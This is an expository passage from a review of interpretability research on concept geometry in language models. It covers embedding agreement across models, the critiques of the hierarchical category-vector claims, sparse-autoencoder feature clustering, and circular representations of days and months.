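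They then tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. Suppose "violin" is missing from the data for model B. To predict its displacement, they find the words that move similarly to "violin" in model A and average those words' displacements in model B, giving the most similar words the most weight. The method takes only the pattern of which words move alike from model A, not their coordinates. The predictions were significantly better than the baseline. Agreement also increased with general ability. Models' scores on a broad knowledge test had a correlation of 0.78 with how closely they matched Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the set.

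This matters for recovering a fractured concept, because some of the distance between counting bricks and counting apples may come from the contexts alone. One could estimate that part from how other concepts move between the same two contexts, subtract it, and check whether the pieces are then close together. If they aren't, the concept is more likely to be split. The experiment by Hu, Niu and Varma used short, artificial sentences, so it is still unclear whether the method works for counting in ordinary text.

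### Translating between spaces without a dictionary

If two embedding spaces have the same shape, it might be possible to match them without knowing which vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues attempted this in 2025 with vec2vec, a method for translating between text embedding models. They trained it on two unrelated collections of vectors, one from each model, with no text in common. The translator had to satisfy three demands:

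1. A second network must be unable to tell the translated vectors from real ones in the target space.
2. Translating a vector there and back must return it to where it started.
3. Vectors that are close together before translation must be close together afterwards.

The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own vectors for the same text. This is strong evidence that the models' embedding spaces share a shape, because the method could rely only on that shape.

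Shape alone is not always enough to match concepts, though. If the twelve months form a perfect ring, it fits onto another such ring in 24 ways, since it can be rotated by any number of months and also flipped. Only the months' relations to other things, such as snow and beaches, can show which fit matches every month with itself.

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of problem with sparse autoencoders trained to share a set of features across networks. They distinguish matching two clouds of vectors as a whole from matching each item with its counterpart. If a mapping between the clouds swapped all the cats with all the dogs, the clouds could still coincide almost perfectly, even though every cat and dog would be in the wrong place. On real embeddings, the methods they tested recovered meaningful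 matches between individual items when 1% of the data came in known pairs, but not without paired data.

Their methods differ from vec2vec's, so this doesn't refute vec2vec's success with text embeddings, but it shows that such success isn't guaranteed. Dhimoila and colleagues also found that a good translation between two spaces doesn't reliably match up their individual features. Two networks can contain the same information but divide it into concepts differently.

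A few known pairs are also needed for a fractured concept. Suppose the brick-counter and the apple-counter each have a row of points for the numbers one to nine. The rows might have the same shape, but it would be much safer to match their points if we already knew that a few pairs, such as "three bricks" and "three apples", represent the same number.

### How a split could hide behind agreement

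When networks with different random starting points end up with similar neighbours, the arrangement probably comes from something they share rather than from an accident of training. That could be the structure of the world, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, or the training text, because most language models learn from much the same web pages. Hu, Niu and Varma report that simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the agreement between their models, and that scrambling the words of the context destroys it. Richer patterns in the shared text could still be responsible. Agreement between text and image networks is better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, but it is also the weakest agreement measured.

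Neither explanation rules out fracture. If bricks and apples rarely appear in the same kinds of text, every network trained on that text might learn one way to count bricks and another to count apples. The networks would then resemble each other because they were all fractured in the same way.

An overall score can also hide a concept that is split in one network. The 1,854 THINGS objects make about 1.7 million pairs, and each object is in only 0.1% of them, so completely misplacing one object's vector would barely change the correlation between two similarity matrices. More importantly, most of these matrices have only one row for each concept. To show that a concept is in several pieces, a matrix needs a row for each context, such as "nine" for bricks and "nine" for apples. If those rows are far apart, one could look for a second network in which they are close. Finding one would show that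 the distance isn't inevitable, and would give a reason to examine the first network's mechanisms for that concept.

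## Animals, plants and other taxonomies, and the control with random words

A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a network that represents this taxonomy should place these concepts close together and also arrange them in a particular way. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what that arrangement should be and looked for it in two language models. Other researchers soon showed that random lists of words produce the same pictures as those in the paper.

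### From word lists to category vectors

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet. Each category's list contains every word at or below it in WordNet's tree, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

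They represented each word by its 2,048-dimensional output vector. They first centred these vectors and applied whitening, the rescaling behind the causal inner product.

The simplest vector for a category is the average of its words' vectors. Park and colleagues adjust this average to give less weight to directions in which the category's words differ from each other. If μ is the average and C is the covariance of the category's words, the category vector ℓ is

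u = C⁻¹μ / |C⁻¹μ|

ℓ = (u · μ) u

Most categories have far fewer words than the embedding space has dimensions, so the formula uses a stabilised estimate of C. It sets the length of ℓ so that the ratio (g · ℓ) / |ℓ|² averages 1 over the vectors g of the words in the list. In the ideal case, the ratio is 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word. If the ratio differed between "cat" and "dog", making animal words more likely would also change the odds between those two words.

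The average ratio is 1 for the words used to build the vector, even if they have nothing in common, so the vector has to be tested on other words. Park and colleagues built each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The left-out words still had ratios near 1, while random words had ratios near 0. Shuffling the output vectors among the words made the ratios of the left-out words fall to about 0 too. Results were similar for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

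This is good evidence that the words in a category share a direction. But the lists contain several forms of each word. If "dog" is in the 70% and "dogs" is in the 30%, some of the success may only reflect the similarity between the two forms.

### Right angles between parent and child

Suppose we add the animal vector to a model's final activation. Animal words should become more likely, but mammals should not become more likely relative to other animals. Park and colleagues prove that the step from "animal" to "mammal" must then be at right angles to the animal vector:

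ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

For example, the vectors could be (3, 0, 0) for "animal", (3, 2, 0) for "mammal" and (3, 0, 2) for "bird". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 9/13, or 0.69, which comes entirely from the coordinate they share with "animal". The theory therefore also predicts that sibling categories lie close together.

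Both predictions held in Gemma-2B. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from it to its child's vector was close to 0, meaning the two were nearly at right angles. The cosines between category vectors also followed the distances in WordNet. Without whitening, the parent vectors and the steps were no longer at right angles.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the step from "plant" to "animal", scaled to length 1, to an activation. On average, the log odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.13, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still changed by a factor of three or more.

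This calculation is weaker evidence than an intervention inside the network would be. At the final layer, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two output vectors, so it is the same in every context, and calculating it doesn't require running the model. Park and colleagues also used the same words to build the vectors and to measure the effect.

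In the last part of the theory, the vectors for a set of categories such as mammals, birds and fish are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a pyramid. In plots of Gemma-2B's output vectors, the words clustered near the corners.

### The same shapes from random words

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on words that do not form a hierarchy. They made five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated words, and found the same right angles and triangles. The shapes also appeared when they kept the animal categories but replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, so in that case the model can't have learned them.

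The polytopes are the easiest to explain, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. The words cluster at the corners because the fitting procedure puts them there. With 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, there is nearly always a direction along which all 100 have exactly the same projection, even if they have nothing in common.

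Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a made-up language. It has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, so whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members and each token's vector has length 1, then

- blegg = (a + b + c)/3
- lant = a
- blegg · lant = 1/3
- blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

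So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, and the nonsense hierarchy has the predicted right angle. (The published example uses the sum of the members instead of the average, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so this particular relation fails.) The vectors for Gemma-2B's roughly 256,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that space are nearly perpendicular.

They conclude that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the polytopes but not quite accurate for the right angles. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were unrelated, they would be nearly perpendicular to each other. If they also had equal length, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal minus animal" would be about −0.71, because subtracting a vector leaves a result that points partly away from it. In the made-up language, the cosine is 0 because token a belongs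 to both categories. The right angle therefore comes from the overlap between the two word lists, and high dimension only keeps the other words from interfering.

Golechha and colleagues also tested emotions. They expected words for joy to have negative projections on the vector for sadness, its opposite, but the projections were near 0. This test is less convincing than the one with random words, because opposites occur in similar contexts and there is little reason to expect their vectors to point in opposite directions. The original team replied that the plot did not include a vector for joy. When they built one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22.

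### What the added controls show

Park and colleagues agreed that their first version had too few baselines and added several. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. They take this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. The cosine of −0.71 for unrelated vectors supports this conclusion, but the control does not rule out overlapping word lists as an explanation, because a random category usually shares few or no words with the child.

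*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) applies the same kind of estimator without nested lists, using activations from texts about 32 mathematical structures in two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The cosine was between −0.67 and −0.68 for a concept and its true parent, and −0.70 for a concept and a random parent, so there was almost no trace of the predicted right angle. Activations for mathematical texts are very different from output vectors for nouns, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it adds to the suspicion that the nested lists produced it.

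Park and colleagues tested whether the overlap between word lists explains the right angles. When they shuffled the vectors but kept the nested lists, the right angles remained, and they proved that nested lists alone can produce them. They then built each category's vector from a random 70% of its words, chosen separately for parent and child. The cosine stayed near 0 (a right angle) with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

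A short calculation supports a more modest conclusion. Suppose the shuffled vectors are all perpendicular and of length 1, each category's vector is a simple average of its words' vectors, and the parent has N words. With full lists, child · parent and parent · parent both equal 1/N, so (child − parent) · parent is 0. With a random 70% of each list, child · parent is still 1/N on average, but parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7N), because an average of fewer perpendicular vectors is longer, and the difference becomes negative. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the cosine between child − parent and parent is about −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues found.

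Real animal words also share a direction, which adds roughly the same amount to both products. If that amount is large, the small discrepancy from sampling hardly matters and the cosine stays near 0. The control therefore confirms that words in a real category have something in common, as the test on left-out words already indicated, but it does not establish a separate geometric rule for hierarchies.

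The evidence from sibling categories is stronger. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have almost no words in common, and their vectors were nearly perpendicular after shuffling. The cosines between the real vectors, however, reflected the categories' positions in WordNet. Neither high dimension nor overlapping lists can explain that difference, so it is the study's best evidence that categories with similar meanings lie close together. The polytopes remain useful only as a way to describe a set of categories. In their reply, the original team called them a natural consequence of giving each category a vector with a definite length.

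### A taxonomy from co-occurrence

If sibling categories really are close, the next question is why. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the explanation of the ring of months to taxonomies. They counted words in Wikipedia and built the table that the simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues factorises. On average, the entry for two words falls exponentially with the number of steps d between them in WordNet:

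f(d) = 1.97 × exp(−1.235 d)

If the vectors reproduced this formula exactly, the cosine would be 0.29 between a word and its parent, 0.08 between two siblings, and 0.007 between two words four steps apart.

The formula also determines which distinctions are strongest. Consider just "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Each word's entry with itself is 1.97. The entry is 0.17 for the two animals and for the two plants, and 0.01 for any animal with any plant. This table has four patterns:

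| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| All four words together | 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |

Word2vec learns strong patterns first, so it should separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones in any tree where every branch divides in two down to the same depth, provided co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in the tree.

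To test this, they drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word, and compared the strongest patterns in the words' vectors with the predicted ones. One baseline shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. A stricter one shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree, which preserves all the similarities among the vectors and changes only which word has which vector.

Vectors made from the Wikipedia counts and Gemma-2B's output vectors both matched the prediction much better than either baseline. Gemma-2B's output vectors also matched it without whitening, so the objection to the right angles doesn't apply here. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B beat the baselines too, but by much less. Nava and Wyart used bare words such as "Cat" as prompts and did not search for a better layer, so these activations may understate how well the models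 represent the taxonomy.

They then made artificial vectors from the formula alone and applied the estimator that Park and colleagues had used. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, while random parents gave a different result. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not come from a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. The formula depends only on distance in WordNet, so the artificial vectors have the tree built in. The evidence from real text is that co-occurrence falls with that distance.

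If text statistics can produce a hierarchy on their own, finding one in a model's output vectors does not show that the model reasons with it. The model may still do so, because a network can use an arrangement it learned from co-occurrence, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

This adds to the worry that context can outweigh a shared function in fractured concepts. Building and food are broad topics, so if the account also holds for activations in context, the split between a brick-counter and an apple-counter could follow one of the first distinctions the network learns.

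### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Many concepts don't fit into a tree. For example, a bat is both a mammal and a flying animal, and neither category contains the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models represent a concept as a combination of attributes, such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and it applies to everything whose projection on that direction exceeds the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes apply, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller.

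Concepts defined in this way form a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most specific concept that includes both and a most general concept that both include. For "mammal" and "flying animal", the first might be "animal" and the second "bat".

Xiong tested the idea on five parts of WordNet, including 7,342 animals. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, proposed 100 attributes for the animals and decided which animals had each one. Xiong then looked for the direction in three language models' final activations that best separated the animals with an attribute from those without it. To predict whether one concept includes another, Xiong checked whether the second scored highly on the attributes most prominent in the first. These are the results for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, as F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found:

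| Method | Attributes | Which concept includes which |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted directions | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| Category averages | 63.7% | 66.7% |
| Random baseline | 45.3% | 47.3% |

Xiong uses a random baseline but does not describe it in detail. It seems to replace the fitted directions with arbitrary ones. Arbitrary directions would fail even if the attributes were real. The nonsense categories raise the separate question of whether the fitting procedure would succeed on made-up attributes. A fair control would assign each attribute to random animals and fit new directions.

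Mistral-7B, another of the models Xiong tested, has 4,096 dimensions. In a space that large, if 7,342 points are randomly divided into two groups, a flat boundary can almost always separate them. A high score is therefore informative only for animals that were not used to fit the boundary. Xiong mentions a training set but does not explain how the animals were split between training and testing.

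The predictions of which concept includes which are harder to dismiss, because the fitting did not use WordNet's links. But GPT-4o's labels already contain much of the same hierarchy, since animals in the same branch tend to have the same attributes. Xiong's examples also suggest the method sometimes finds neighbours instead of true combinations. Its top ten results for concepts that belong to both "dog" and "wolf" include "beagle" and "spaniel", which are dogs but not wolves.

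### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of category structure should measure the result on words that were not used to compute the category vectors, and should keep all forms of a word together, either in the set used to compute the vectors or in the test set. It should also apply the full procedure to made-up categories with the same sizes and nesting as the real ones and words of similar frequency, so that only the meaning differs.

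Testing the relation between a parent category and its child requires separate word lists. For example, a researcher could build the vector for "animal" from half of the animal words and the vector for "mammal" from the mammals in the other half, so that words shared by the two lists could no longer produce a right angle. Vectors made from co-occurrence counts are another useful baseline, because comparing a language model with them shows whether it has learned anything about the taxonomy beyond which words appear together.

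Tests also need to go beyond the output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues works only for concepts that are single tokens, which excludes most names. It also distinguishes testing whether a concept's parent can be recovered or changed from the stricter test of whether the change fits the rest of the hierarchy. Under the stricter test, if an edit turns Babe Ruth from a baseball player into a painter, the model should also stop treating him as an athlete.

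Researchers need the same precautions when they join the pieces of a fractured concept. The average of any two vectors of equal length is perpendicular to the difference between that average and either vector. Even if the two vectors are perpendicular to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The vectors for counting bricks and describing violins would therefore look like children of a common parent even if they had nothing in common. When researchers test a joined vector for counting in new contexts, they should check that it works better than the average of two unrelated vectors.

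## Dictionary features: do those that fire together also point the same way?

Category vectors start from word lists that people choose, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of feature directions from a network's activations alone. Researchers then interpret each feature by reading the texts on which it fires. If features with related meanings have similar directions, the researchers' choice of categories can't be the reason.

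### The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model's activations and noticed that the features came in clusters, such as several for Arabic script and several for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They put the directions from three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on one UMAP plot and found the same clusters. But all three dictionaries were trained on the same activations, so a concept found by all three would appear three times in nearly the same place.

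*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a summary of the work, Anthropic listed some of the features closest to it. They included other local sights (Alcatraz and Ghirardelli Square), the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, the earthquake of 1906, and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The features near one for "inner conflict" included relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

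The two lists show different kinds of closeness. The bridge's neighbours are related to it as coffee is to a cup. They share a place with it, but none of them is another bridge. The neighbours of "inner conflict" share a meaning, although a text about a breakup and a text about a logical inconsistency may have little else in common. Both lists are selected examples, so they don't show how typical either kind of closeness is.

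### Why overlap looked like a cost

These clusters surprised researchers because the theory of superposition treated overlap between features as a drawback. Suppose a network detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8 and only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the first will seem to be present with strength 0.8. This false signal is called interference. The network can filter it out by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero, but a threshold of 0.8 would also remove real signals weaker than 0.8.

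In small artificial networks with rare, unrelated features, training kept their directions well apart. Large models have plenty of room to do the same. In the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2b, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.02. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues from this that superposition alone can't explain where features lie.

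Bricken and colleagues suggest that features point the same way when they have similar effects, which doesn't require them to fire together. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different kinds of text, but all of them should lead the model to predict a space and a capital letter.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation that does. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to rebuild the lists. Its estimate for word i is

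ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the word's vector, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum over all other words j is the interference. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so a positive dot product between their vectors usually pushes the estimate in the right direction. Interference then helps, and the vectors can be shorter.

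If the network filters out interference, each vector needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies on helpful overlap, the squared lengths need only add up to the number of dimensions, which was 200 in the tightest case that Prieto and colleagues plotted. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlap. In their plots, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less clearly at 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back. If language models work the same way, features that fire together should have similar directions.

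### Measuring co-firing

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that fire together also point the same way. They used a published dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, of which an average of 41 fire on each token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to 1,024 tokens from each, and split these into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens.

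A raw count of shared blocks would mostly show which features are common. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither fires, m₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, and m₀₁ the number in which only the second fires. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks in which each feature does and does not fire. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

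Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both fire in 50. Then φ = (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000, or 0.44. If they were independent, both would fire in only 10 blocks and φ would be 0. The Jaccard index, which Li and colleagues also tried, has no fixed value for independent features. Two independent features that each fire in 900 of the 1,000 blocks would both fire in 810 and have a Jaccard index of 0.82.

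Next, they grouped the features by spectral clustering, which treats the phi values as link strengths in a network and cuts it where the links are weak. This step did not use the features' directions. With two groups, which they call lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They determined what each lobe responded to by checking which one was most active in each type of document.

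### A huge significance and a modest effect

Li and colleagues clustered the same features again by the cosines between their directions, then measured how well this grouping matched the one based on co-firing. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The score was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

The agreement was slight, even though it was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels produce. Li and colleagues give the score only in a chart, whose scale is marked from 0 to 0.06, and a rough calculation also gives 0.06. If both methods divide 16,384 features into two equal groups, the scores for shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, and 954 times that is about 0.06. The two groupings would then match on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. When Li and colleagues used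 more groups, up to about a thousand, the score stayed below 0.3.

The significance is so high because there are so many features. With a tenth as many, the same 64% would be only about 95 standard deviations above chance. This significance shows that the relationship is not an accident, but it is a poor guide to how useful the relationship would be for predicting one feature's neighbours.

In a second test, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, using 80% of the features for training and the rest for testing. The result was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. The chart is marked from 50% to 80%, which suggests an accuracy of around 80%, compared with 50% for guessing between two lobes. This effect is much stronger than the one in the first test, but the two results are compatible. The classifier uses the lobe labels to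 learn which direction separates the lobes best, while clustering by cosine has no labels and divides the features along whatever differences are largest. So the directions contain a good deal of information about subject matter, but it isn't the main thing that determines the clusters.

A third comparison is closer to how one would search for a split concept. Li and colleagues took each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine and calculated phi for each pair. Nearer neighbours had higher phi, though the pattern was weaker at layer 0, where many features stand for single words.

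Near-duplicate features could partly explain all three results, since two copies of one feature would point the same way and fire in the same documents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats a high cosine between feature directions as a sign of redundancy. Some close pairs represent different things, such as Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would still be worth repeating the tests without the closest pairs.

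### Parallelograms hidden by word length

Li and colleagues also searched the dictionary for analogies like the one between "king" and "queen". If the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" matches the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" in direction and length, the four points form a parallelogram. If only the directions match, they form a trapezoid. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. The researchers planned to calculate the difference between the two features in each pair and cluster these differences, so that each cluster would correspond to one relation, such as country to capital.

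The search found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the activations for word pairs with a known relation. The difference between the two words' activations varied most from pair to pair along a direction that mainly reflected word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are almost equal in length, so the difference between country and capital pointed in a different direction for each pair. They call a direction like the one for word length a distractor.

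An invented example shows how much one distractor, here word length, can lower the cosine between two steps. Suppose the step from country to capital adds 3 to one coordinate, and each letter of a word adds 1 to another. The step from "Austria" to "Vienna" is then (3, −1), and the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" is (3, −7). Their cosine is 0.66, but it would be 1 without the second coordinate.

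They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis. They grouped the differences by relation, and the method kept the directions that vary a lot between groups but little within them. Afterwards, the differences formed much tighter clusters, and the shapes were much closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

The method looks for directions that make the given groups tight, so that improvement is partly built in. As with category vectors, the convincing test is on pairs left out of the fitting. The demonstration also used activations for known pairs, so it doesn't show that the dictionary's features form parallelograms. The journal version of the paper rightly concludes only that such shapes "may be revealed" by removing distractors.

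The kind of object being counted could similarly be a distractor, but finding the directions to remove would again require a few pairs already known to match.

### How much the dictionary adds

Li and colleagues say they have not explained why features are arranged as they are. The autoencoder's training may create some of the pattern. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features, u and v, that often fire together. If the dictionary learns the mixtures u + 0.3v and v + 0.3u, the cosine between the mixtures is 0.55. The features would then seem to point in similar directions because they fire together, even though they are perpendicular in the network.

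Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, show that this kind of mixing occurs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that a dictionary with too few entries blends correlated features, because training penalises squared error, which is lower when several features are rebuilt imperfectly than when one is rebuilt perfectly. When two features tend *not* to occur together, the dictionary blends a negative amount of one into the other. Mixing can therefore raise the cosine between features that fire together and lower it between features that tend not to. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar problem when the autoencoder lets too many or too few features fire at once. The average size of the cosines between directions was lowest at the correct setting, but nobody knows that setting for a real language model.

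Training can also make features that fire together point in different directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) analyses an autoencoder that uses the same length-1 vector to detect a feature and to rebuild it, with no added constants. If two features fire with strengths z₁ and z₂, and their directions d₁ and d₂ have cosine ρ, the rebuilt activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Reading the first feature back from it gives z₁ + ρz₂, which equals z₁ only if ρ is 0, so training pushes this autoencoder to make features perpendicular if they fire on the same input. In experiments on the small language model Pythia-160M, autoencoders with these constraints reduced the overlap between features that fired together, while those with added constants or separate vectors for detecting and rebuilding allowed helpful overlap to remain. Whether features that fire together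 point the same way therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder.

Both effects involve features that fire on the same token, whereas Li and colleagues counted features that fired within the same block of 256 tokens. A travel article can mention the bridge in one sentence and Alcatraz in the next, so the two features can fire in the same block but never on the same token. If pairs that share documents but never a token still pointed in similar directions, mixing would be a much less likely explanation.

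At layer 12, the variance of the dictionary's feature directions falls steadily across successive principal directions, roughly as the rank to the power −0.47, so the hundredth has about a ninth of the variance of the first. The raw activations follow this power law much less clearly, so the autoencoder may have added it. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each feature counts once in the dictionary however rarely it fires, while common features dominate the activations.

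### Other dictionaries

Retraining a dictionary from a different random start would show whether the neighbourhoods are stable. The title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests they may not be. But many features recur. When Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained copies of their small model, the typical feature's firing had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. A broad division such as code against English could survive retraining even if a particular feature's nearest neighbours changed.

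The closest study to a replication uses the same language model with larger dictionaries. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 65,000 features at each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more clearly separated in deep ones. One small neighbourhood contained both foods and an animal (sugar, honey and bee). Others were less coherent. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour, which looks like a confusion between two uses of the word.

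Yan and colleagues selected features by comparing descriptions that a language model had written from the texts on which the features fire. They did not measure how often features fire together or compare the neighbourhoods with a random baseline. Their work supports the claim that related features are often close, but doesn't test whether features that fire together are close. The evidence for that link still comes mainly from one dictionary at one layer, plus the word-list experiment by Prieto and colleagues, which reproduced its main results on a second collection of web text.

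### Pieces that never fire together

If closeness depended only on which features fire together, it would be little help in finding a fractured concept. A feature that counts bricks and one that counts apples would rarely fire together, so they would have a low phi and would not lie close to each other. The Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrates this risk, since its listed neighbours relate to San Francisco rather than to other bridges.

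The features for full stops are more encouraging. They fire in different contexts, so they rarely or never fire on the same token, but they can still point the same way because they lead to the same prediction. Two counters that both produce "nine" might be close for the same reason. The most promising pairs would therefore have a high cosine and a low phi, because a shared subject can't explain their closeness.

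The analysis by Costa and Tolooshams includes a measure that makes such pairs easy to recognise:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the cosine between two features, π is how often they fire on the same input, and M is the average product of their strengths when they do. Two features with a large ρ and a π near zero point in similar directions but almost never interfere. Such pairs would include both alternatives and pieces of one concept. For example, Bricken and colleagues found two base64 features with very similar predictions but a real difference, since one fires on letters and the other on digits.

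The type of autoencoder also matters. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard designs push all features toward being perpendicular, which could separate true pieces of a concept. The paper describes an alternative that selects features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained. This design allows closely aligned features if they don't fire on the same input, so it should better preserve the pairs that a search for pieces would need.

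A feature with a close direction would still be only a candidate for an apple-counter. An autoencoder uses one set of vectors to detect features and another to rebuild activations, and the cosines in these studies compare the second set. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can have the right direction for rebuilding and yet almost never fire, because another feature represents the same input instead. To be confirmed, the candidate would have to fire when the model counts apples, and suppressing it would have to change the model's answer.

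## Days, months and temperatures: one concept spread over many features

Some clusters of dictionary features are parts of a single shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months each lie in calendar order around a ring in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A ring needs at least two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions has to spread it over several features. Rings are therefore a good test of whether researchers can find the pieces of a concept and put them together.

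### Finding the rings

Engels and colleagues grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by the cosine between their directions. In the simplest version of their method, they linked any two features whose cosine exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They rebuilt the activations using only the features in one cluster and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a ring in one cluster, the months formed a ring in another, and the years of the 20th century formed a ring in a third.

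This method can group all seven days because it follows links from one feature to the next. If the directions for the seven days are evenly spaced around a ring, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 would link Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on back to Monday. A search that took only Monday's immediate neighbours would find Sunday and Tuesday and miss the other four days.

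A cluster of features does not always form one multi-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude may vary independently, and breeds of dog may each have their own direction and never occur together. In either case, they are better described as separate features. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 on how far they were from both cases, and the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other clusters that made sense to a human reader.

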